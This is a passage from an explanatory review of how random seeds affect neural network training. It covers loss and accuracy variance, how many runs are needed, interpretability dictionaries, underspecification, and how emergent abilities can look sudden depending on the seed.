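If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add up to a standard deviation of 0.47 points, not 0.26. The one-bit experiment explains the discrepancy. For each run, Summers and Dinneen picked a weight in the first layer and changed it by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though the final gap was only about 0.1 points. Training amplifies almost any difference to about the same final size, whatever its source.

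The same pattern appeared in a small language model and on ImageNet. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the one-bit change caused only about half the usual disagreement. In a linear model, it changed no test predictions.

The result also depends on the length of training, because a tiny difference between runs needs time to have its full effect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with pairs of runs that differed only in one starting weight, which was multiplied by 1.001 in one of them. After 128 epochs, these pairs disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. After short training, they disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5%, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with different seeds.

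The effect of a change also depends on when it is made. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of an image classifier with identical randomness and changed a single weight in one of them. A change at the very start reliably led the copies to different solutions, with a region of higher loss between them. Similarly tiny changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variation in accuracy even when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs. These results are compatible because their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once.

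Language models are often trained on most of their text only once, so it is unclear whether their training counts as short or long in Jordan's sense. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the predictions of several 300-million-parameter models. They got most of the benefit of averaging when the models differed only in starting weights or only in data order, but these models were trained on the same text many times. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting weights differed.

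Hardware randomness may matter less than the seed. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), two runs of a 79-million-parameter model with the same seed had perplexities of 39.50 and 39.54 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). The standard deviation between seeds was 2.25. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows that repeating a seed may not change the results as much as using a new one.

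A seed's score does not seem to come from its starting weights or its data order alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data order of every other seed, which required 90 complete pretraining runs. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). Each combination had only one run, so some of this could be noise. Still, it is safer to vary both than to keep one fixed and assume that the results carry over.

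Researchers sometimes keep one source of randomness fixed by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that its training program used the seed to set the starting weights but not to shuffle the data, so all three runs saw the data in the same order. The paper therefore treats its standard deviations as lower bounds. Based on Jordan's results, the underestimate should be larger in short training runs than in long ones.

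### Which process the runs repeat

"We ran it again with another seed" can mean at least three things in research on learned features:

- Retraining the network shows which features and circuits the training recipe tends to produce.
- Retraining a dictionary on one fixed network shows how much the dictionary depends on its own starting point. The network's features cannot differ, because there is only one network.
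- Rerunning a circuit search on one fixed network, for instance with a new random sample of prompts, shows how reliable the search is. (A circuit search disables parts of a network to find out which ones a computation needs.)

These are different ensembles, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, 58% of features had no match even when both dictionaries came from the same network. So if a researcher trains one dictionary on each of two separately trained networks and finds that 35% of the features match, they can't conclude that the other 65% depend on the network's seed.

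For any measured quantity X, such as the number of dictionary features about law, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(X) = variance between networks of their average X + average variance of X within one network

Variation in learned features across runs comes partly from training the network and partly from training the dictionary. Training one dictionary per network shows only their combined effect. Separating the two sources requires training at least two dictionaries on each of several networks. The same design works for circuit searches.

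A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than they would with different seeds. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the layers of its Gemma 2 language models. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between the SAEs of adjacent layers, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

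Two SAEs with the same seed and dimensions can start with identical dictionaries. Adjacent layers also tend to have similar activations, so feature 500 in one layer's SAE and feature 500 in the next layer's SAE could start from the same direction and move towards the same feature. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed. The reported agreement between layers is therefore likely too high, but measuring the excess would require retraining the SAEs with different seeds.

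### How many runs

Self-averaging is a claim about variance, and variance is hard to estimate from a few runs. If X is roughly Gaussian and n runs give a sample variance s², then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where σ² is the true variance. Such a distribution has mean n − 1 and variance 2(n − 1), so the relative error of s² is

√(2/(n − 1)).

Detecting rare outcomes and supporting claims that a feature appears "in every run" also require many runs. An outcome with probability p is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 5.4%. Its last column gives the lowest true recurrence rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with a feature appearing in all n runs.

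| Runs | Relative error of the variance | Chance of missing a 5.4% outcome | Lowest plausible recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 85% | 37% |
| 5 | 71% | 76% | 55% |
| 10 | 47% | 57% | 74% |
| 25 | 29% | 25% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | 6% | 94% |

A sample of ten runs would therefore miss the outcome more often than not, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 54 runs. A feature found in all ten runs might still be missing from a quarter of the ensemble.

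Comparing ten runs in pairs gives 45 comparisons, but still only ten independent observations. Each run appears in nine of those pairs, so one unusual run affects nine comparisons.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming the true standard deviation is 4.4, they calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points, their largest effect, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

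The scores don't look Gaussian either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail, but a single failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Other quantities varied much less across the same three runs. The typical length of the model's reasoning, for example, stayed between 132 and 152 words. The number of runs needed therefore depends on the quantity being measured, and a pilot study can help estimate how many.

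Using the same seeds for both recipes in a comparison can reduce the number of runs needed. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, pairing runs this way cut the standard deviation by about 30%, which roughly halves that number. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the baseline score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from the new method varied by only 0.2 points. Pairing should help less as training gets longer if small differences between the two recipes grow until the shared seed no longer matters.

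In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to decide when a set of runs represents its training process. For two-class classifiers, they record how strongly each network favours one class over the other on each test item. They then calculate what fraction of the items they would have to discount for one network's distribution of these values to match the average distribution over many networks. This detects differences that accuracy doesn't show. But it compares only distributions, so two networks could match while giving different answers to the same items.

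### Several model sizes

A test of self-averaging compares relative variances at different sizes, and estimates of these variances are very uncertain when there are few runs. If the true variance is the same at two sizes, estimates from ten runs at each, with Gaussian-distributed results, will differ by a factor of less than about four 95% of the time. With five runs at each size, that factor rises to nearly 10, and with three it is 39.

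Training settings and network shape also complicate the comparison. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, whereas weight decay and the Adam optimizer made it less stable. A wide, shallow network was more stable than a narrow, deep one with a similar number of parameters. If the settings or shape change with network size, they can produce a trend in variance that size itself does not cause.

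Few collections of language models have enough training runs. Van der Wal et al. compare their PolyPythias with three earlier collections: the MultiBERTs (Sellam et al.), GPT-2 models (Karamcheti et al.), and Llama-2-7B models (Madaan et al.). BERT is an older type of model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

| Collection | Sizes (parameters) | Runs | Intermediate versions | Public |
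|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | one (BERT-base) | 25 | 28, for five runs only | yes |
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 10 in total | 600 per run | yes |
| Llama-2-7B | 7B | 10 | 21 analysed | no |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 per run | yes |

The MultiBERTs are best for finding rare outcomes, but only PolyPythias has enough model sizes to show a trend. Its largest model has 29 times as many parameters as its smallest. If relative variance were inversely proportional to parameter count, it would fall 29-fold, which would be easy to detect with ten runs per size. If it were inversely proportional to the fourth root of parameter count, it would fall only 2.3-fold, too little to distinguish from no change by comparing the smallest and largest models.

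PolyPythias also includes 160-million-parameter variants that change only the starting weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. The overall pattern held under both changes, though data order may have had slightly more effect.

Studies of larger models rarely use more than a few seeds. *Physics of Language Models* used eight at 1.3 billion parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes repeated seeds as uncommon at this scale and mostly uses three, at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters. The range of sizes is useful, but three runs per size could reveal only a very large change in variance.

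One of its 1.3-billion-parameter configurations has only two usable runs because training failed on the third seed. Leaving out failed runs restricts the ensemble to what the recipe produces when training succeeds. The same problem arises with the two PolyPythias runs whose loss spiked. Ensembles with and without failed runs are both worth studying, but leaving out failures at only some model sizes could create or hide a trend.

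*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, not to represent the range of possible models. Training more seeds of one recipe would show which features that recipe produces, but not whether other recipes produce the same ones.

### Reinitializing only the upper layers

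One substitute for a full new run is to keep a trained network's lower layers, give the upper layers new random weights and train again. This takes less compute, so it could provide many runs of a model that is impractical to train repeatedly from scratch.

The weakness is that all these runs share a parent, so their lower-layer features start out identical and their new upper layers learn from the same inputs. In the variance formula above, with parent networks in place of networks, the runs capture only the variance within one parent, not the variance between parents. Freezing the lower layers guarantees that they agree across runs, but even if they keep training, they may not change much. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. However, the size of the bias is hard to predict, since longer pretraining made some language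 models less stable when fine-tuned.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) kept the main layers of a model trained on formal logic, replaced the parts that read and output words, and trained three copies on ordinary text with different seeds. The three copies had very similar patterns of resemblance between their layers. But they all started from the same main layers, so this doesn't show that three independent runs would agree as closely.

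Partial restarts are more informative when their results differ. If an upper-layer feature appears in only some restarts, even though the lower layers all started from the same parent, it probably depends on the seed in full runs too. If it appears in every restart, only full runs can show whether it would also appear with a different parent.

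## Testing whether loss and accuracy agree

Loss and accuracy do not depend on how a network's units are numbered, so in theory they should agree between runs. Comparing scores is not quite enough to test this, because a score on a finite test set reflects both real differences between networks and luck on particular test items. Jordan separated the two by training one small image classifier 240,000 times.

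### Lucky seeds

Jordan trained a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length, and scored every run on the same 10,000 test images. The 0-epoch networks kept their random starting weights.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
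| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Mean accuracy after 64 epochs was 94.42%, but the luckiest runs exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average. A researcher could therefore seem to improve the classifier just by trying many seeds.

To find out whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks, Jordan divided the test images into two halves of 5,000. A better network should do well on both. After short training, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

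### The independent-errors formula

The variation that remains after 64 epochs comes almost entirely from individual images. For test image i, let e_i be 1 if a run gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Over the ensemble of runs, e_i has mean ε_i, the share of runs that get the image wrong, and variance ε_i(1 − ε_i). A run's error rate is the average of e_i over the n test images. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms, so

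Var(error rate) = (1/n²) × [Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i) + Σ Cov(e_i, e_j)]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different images. Suppose that a mistake on one image makes a run neither more nor less likely to get any other image wrong. The covariances are then zero, which leaves

Var(error rate) = (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

Accuracy has the same variance, since it is just 1 minus the error rate.

Jordan tested this assumption on pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

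The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and the measured value was 0.149. A cruder model, which gives every image the same 5.58% chance of error, overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the variance comes from a minority of images on which the runs disagree. Images that nearly every run gets right, or nearly every run gets wrong, add almost nothing to it.

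Total accuracy is stable because many seed-dependent errors cancel, with each run making nearly as many mistakes that the other avoids. After long training, two runs disagree on about 5% of the images (about 500), but their total numbers of correct answers typically differ by only about 20.

The small gap between 0.145 and 0.149 is also informative. If some runs are really better than others, they are less likely to err on any image, so errors on different images become positively correlated. The average covariance between two randomly chosen images is in fact exactly the variance of the true error rate, meaning the error rate on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan therefore estimates the true variance by subtracting the independent-errors prediction from the measured variance (and multiplying by n/(n − 1), which hardly matters for 10,000 images). With the rounded figures above,

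√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points.

Jordan's own figure is 0.033. Real differences between networks account for only about a twentieth of the variance in test accuracy.

### Averaging over test items and averaging over units

The n in this formula is the number of test images, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. A test set of a million images would reduce the part due to individual images from 0.145 to 0.0145 points. The standard deviation of accuracy would then be about 0.036, close to the true spread of 0.033, and adding more images would barely reduce it.

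The theory of finite-width variance predicts that the 0.033 shrinks as the network grows, which would be self-averaging. Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment used a single network size, so it can't test this prediction.

Ignoring the difference can produce a false trend. Jordan shows that for two-class problems the variance of test accuracy is approximately

error rate / (2n)

as long as real differences between runs are small and the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration here means that if 30% of runs call certain images positive, about 30% of those images really are positive. More generally, take the images that a fraction q of runs call positive. A fraction q of them are positive, and 1 − q of the runs get those wrong. The rest are negative, and q of the runs get those wrong. The average error rate on these images is therefore 2q(1 − q), while the variance of each e_i is q(1 − q), exactly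 half as much. Across all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, this formula matched the measured spread closely (R² = 0.996).

Suppose that a larger network halves the error rate from 10% to 5%. The variance in accuracy also roughly halves, although nothing has averaged out over the network's units. The relative variance of the error rate roughly doubles, because it is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and that square has fallen to a quarter. A plot against network size could therefore show runs becoming more alike if it used the variance in accuracy, or less alike if it used the relative variance of the error rate, when the only cause was the finite test set. Subtracting the independent-errors term first avoids this.

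### Loss in language models

A language model's loss measures how much probability the model gives to each correct next token, averaged over a large amount of text. It can therefore show small differences that a count of right and wrong answers misses.

Kim and colleagues measured the spread of the loss across runs when they changed both seeds, only the seed for the starting weights, or only the seed for the data order. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, did the same for a smaller model trained on much more text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports the spread for a larger model, but each run used a different sample of training text, so the spread reflects differences in the text as well as the seed.

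| Source | Parameters | Training text | What differed | Runs | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M | 6B tokens | Starting weights and data order | 5 | 0.0027 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300M | 200M tokens, repeated | Starting weights and data order | 5 | 0.0082 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300M | 200M tokens, repeated | Starting weights | 5 | 0.0076 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300M | 200M tokens, repeated | Data order | 5 | 0.0072 |
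| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5B | 1B tokens, repeated | Sample of training text | 3 per setting | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

All these spreads are small. A loss difference of 0.0027 means that one model gives the correct token about 0.3% more probability than the other, averaged as a geometric mean.

The three values for the 300M model resemble the results for image classifiers, where any one source of randomness produced nearly the full variation. But a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the order of the three values means little. If the two sources added up independently, the combined spread would be 0.0105, which five runs can't rule out.

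The table also doesn't show how the spread changes with model size, because the models differ in how much text they saw, how often it was repeated and how large their training batches were, any of which could affect the spread. In the 1.5B model, the largest spread was 15 times the smallest, but batch size, learning rate and the number of passes through the data all changed between settings.

Almost all of the spread in the 50M model's loss comes from real differences between runs, unlike the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Ajroldi and colleagues used a validation set of 204,800 sequences and estimated that its finite size contributed a standard deviation of only 0.0006. Subtracting this leaves the seed effect almost unchanged. Even that probably overcorrects, since all five runs used the same validation text and an unusually hard sample would have raised every run's loss.

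Runs can differ more during training than at the end. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), when only the starting weights or only the data order changed, the smoothed training-loss curves of a 124M model differed by roughly 0.011 to 0.016, averaged over all of training.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks usually have far fewer items than a validation set, so their scores vary more. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The last column below applies Jordan's formula. For a given mean score m on n questions, the variance under independent errors is largest when every question is equally hard, so it cannot exceed m(1 − m)/n.

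| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation (points) | Most that independent errors could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.1 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, rating full answers | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

COPA scores varied 17 times as much as HellaSwag scores, but COPA has only 100 questions. Independent errors could account for both spreads.

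They do not seem to account for the standard version of MMLU, in which a model picks A, B, C or D. Ten runs leave some doubt about the 0.49, but the average over 21 points in training was higher, at 0.57. These models scored close to the 25% expected by chance. A model that is guessing probably picks one letter more often than the others, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct, and its errors on different questions are not independent. When Madaan and colleagues scored the same questions by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, the spread fell to 0.12.

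Madaan and colleagues also found that scores based on probabilities varied much less than accuracy, relative to their means. On COPA, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation was 39 for accuracy and 662 for probability. However, COPA questions have two options, so guessing gives 0.5, and the mean probability was only 0.538. Subtracting 0.5 from each mean lowers the ratios to about 14 and 47. Probability is still steadier, but most of its apparent advantage came from measuring the means from zero instead of from chance.

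Another part of the variation would appear even within one run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (*Signal and Noise*, 2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these models were generally those whose scores also fluctuated most late in a single run. Over the last 30 saved versions of one 1B model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points. Averaging the scores of several late versions of each run should therefore give a cleaner comparison between seeds than using only the last version.

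The evidence for larger models is thin. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that in its 3-billion-parameter experiment, the new method's effect had the same sign in every category of downstream task for all three seeds. A narrower measure, how well the model retrieved earlier text word for word, improved for two seeds and got slightly worse for the third.

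### Agreement on single answers

Across the PolyPythias runs, models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy, but their individual answers often differed. On half of the eight tasks, even the largest model did no better than guessing. Similar accuracy on those tasks is not evidence of consistent learning, because models that guess all get about the same score.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

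κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Here a is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each run chooses each option. If there are four options and both runs choose each equally often, c is 0.25, and the observed κ of about 0.5 means that the runs agree on 62.5% of questions. For comparison, fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers agree on about 95% of images in ten equally common categories, which gives a κ of about 0.94.

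Agreement between the runs' answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models at first chose the same wrong default answers, so high agreement can mean that runs share a crude strategy.

Model size may matter more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The runs first became more alike, then quickly diverged. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smallest. This is some evidence that individual predictions depend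 less on the seed as models grow. Agreement was also better for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words.

Models trained with different seeds can disagree enough that combining their predictions lowers the loss. On the curve fitted by Kim and colleagues, a single 300M model has a loss of about 3.60, and changing the seed changes this by less than 0.01. Combining the predictions of three such models lowered the loss to below 3.43. Combining identical predictions would have changed nothing, so the three models had made substantially different predictions even though their losses were almost the same.

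### Where the agreement fails

Jordan's result depends on training for long enough. After 4 epochs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56. The estimated true spread was 0.52, so at this stage some seeds did produce better networks than others.

Setting the learning rate too high has a similar effect. Doubling it from its best value raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the true variance about fivefold. In the language models of Ajroldi and colleagues, higher learning rates or smaller batches made the seed's effect on the loss up to three times as large.

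Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset can be much less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so the larger model's variance was about a hundred times greater. Larger models therefore do not always vary less between runs. Choosing the best of many seeds would have been worthwhile for the larger model but nearly useless for the smaller one. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tuning experiment, variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

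Pretraining can also fail in a minority of runs. Van der Wal and colleagues classed only two of the fifty PolyPythias runs as outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. These were the same two runs that had loss spikes, and both trained models with 410 million parameters. Two of the ten runs at that size failed, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

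In these two runs, statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, departed from their usual course long before the scores fell. This warning is of limited use so far, because predicting a run's final accuracy from these statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Even stable, fully trained networks can differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Jordan estimated that the true standard deviation of accuracy across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

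## Testing behaviour on new kinds of input

Jordan's finding that long-trained runs barely differ in true accuracy applies to test data from the same source as the training data. If two runs learn different rules that give the same answers on such data, their scores will match until someone tests them on inputs where the rules disagree.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the best-known early example, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

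McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for detecting models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the judge", although the words are the same. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. In most of the 30 HANS categories, however, all the runs did about equally well or equally badly, and on one category with passive verbs no run got more than 4% right.

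According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the failed runs and the relatively successful ones lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the resulting flaws, which vary from run to run, from the more familiar failure in which networks learn a shortcut that works on the training data. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the suspicious moles in a set of training photographs, every run should learn to look for ink.

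In one test, D'Amour and colleagues used 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on the standard test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors on 50,000 images could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so some of these networks do handle pixelation better than others. Their standard accuracy did little to predict which ones. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and found that the pretraining seed, as well as the fine-tuning seed, affected results on tests like McCoy's.

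Small artificial tasks show more clearly how the runs differ. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules gave the same result for every question in the training data. All 50 seeds scored 100% on the ordinary test. On sentences where the rules give different results, the runs that had stabilised scored either 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between rules during training.

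The training data affected how likely a run was to learn each rule. The models were also trained to copy statements, and when none of these statements had a clause in the middle, such as "that can swim", all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When 10% of the copied statements were of a simpler kind and the rest had such clauses, some of the stable runs learned one rule and some learned the other.

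Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained 75 small models, three seeds at each of 25 settings, on documents in which an old value for some fact appears several times and then the new value appears once. The rules "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" always give the same answer on these documents, so the training objective does not favour either. All 75 models scored at least 99.9%.

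The researchers then edited 400 test documents so that the new value became the common one, and counted how often the model's preference shifted as the rarity rule predicts. At one setting, it did so in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents for the three seeds. The 10% and 98% results were both highly statistically significant, in opposite directions, so a researcher with only one of those runs would have drawn a confident conclusion that the other contradicts. Testing that run on more documents would not have revealed the disagreement. An earlier step, when the models stopped copying from a fixed position and began to look up the right fact, did happen at a similar time across seeds.

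### Two clusters on longer inputs

Fifty or 100 runs are enough to show that outcomes differ, but more are needed to show how their distribution changes with model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to count from one number to another or to add two numbers. They used 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the counting models on sequences of length up to 30 and tested them at length 60. For addition, they trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40.

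At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly solved the longer problems and one that mostly failed.

The two clusters of runs could have been an artefact of the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if any digit was wrong. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, gets a whole 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that is 99% accurate per digit. A modest difference in per-digit accuracy could therefore produce a large difference in scores. Zhao and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves, and the runs still formed two clusters.

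They found something similar in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, with 80 runs for each mixture.

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% on the MMLU test.
- With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more.
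- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or more.

Guessing gives 25%, so a run near 0% is failing to produce valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between runs that had relearned the multiple-choice format and runs that had not, and relearning the format is less impressive than answering the questions. But the split also appeared in the loss on the test answers, while the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single peak. Partial restarts like these should, if anything, understate the differences between full runs.

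### How a gradual change looks sudden

Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. They usually train one model per size, so a smooth change in the odds of success can look like a threshold. In this made-up example, a failed run scores 0 and a successful run scores 90:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean over many runs | One series of single runs | Another series |
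|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 18 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 36 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 54 | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 72 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 95% | 85.5 | 90 | 90 |

In the first series, the ability seems to appear at size 2, and in the second, at size 5. About 55% of such series have a single clean jump like these, and most of the others go up and down. Using the same seed number at every size would not help, because the starting weights it generates for one size are not meaningfully related to those for another.

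The most common score also jumps from 0 to 90 when the chance of success passes 50%. In Zhao and colleagues' addition models, the most common accuracy likewise rose sharply at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually.

There can also be a real threshold in depth or width, below which no run succeeds. One-layer models never solved the longer counting problems, however wide they were. In the addition task, the successful cluster appeared suddenly once the models had enough layers or width, well before they were large enough for most runs to succeed.

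As model size increased, the successful cluster came to contain most of the runs. In the largest models, the failing cluster disappeared for counting but not for addition. Qwen2.5-1.5B, three times the size of the first Qwen model, relearned the MMLU format in every run with the same 10% mixture that had led some runs of the smaller model to succeed and others to fail.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same trend in the PolyPythias, ordinary pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues had described as largely stable. On one prompt, some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers correctly. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do so, although at different points in training. However, the prompt was easy, and ten runs cannot rule out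 occasional failures.

The improvement within a run was abrupt and coincided with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues took these patterns from the first saved version of a model that could do the task and imposed them on the version just before it. This change alone recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier version's main shortcoming was that it attended to the wrong words.

Larger models do not always agree across runs, however. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds, most three-layer models scored around 70% on the sentences that separate the two rules, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time.

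### Pretraining runs that fine-tune differently

Changing the task can also reveal differences between training runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer transformer with 278 seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared as codes, without coordinates, so each network could learn the geography only from the statements.

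They then fine-tuned every network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups, so a network needed a single map covering both.

The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Networks whose pretraining had never related the two groups reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park do not count a score below about that level as generalization. By that standard, 216 of the 278 runs failed. They call a score of at least 0.30 good, and only 15 runs (5.4%) reached it. The scores vary continuously and do not form two clear clusters, so the number of good runs depends on the cut-off.

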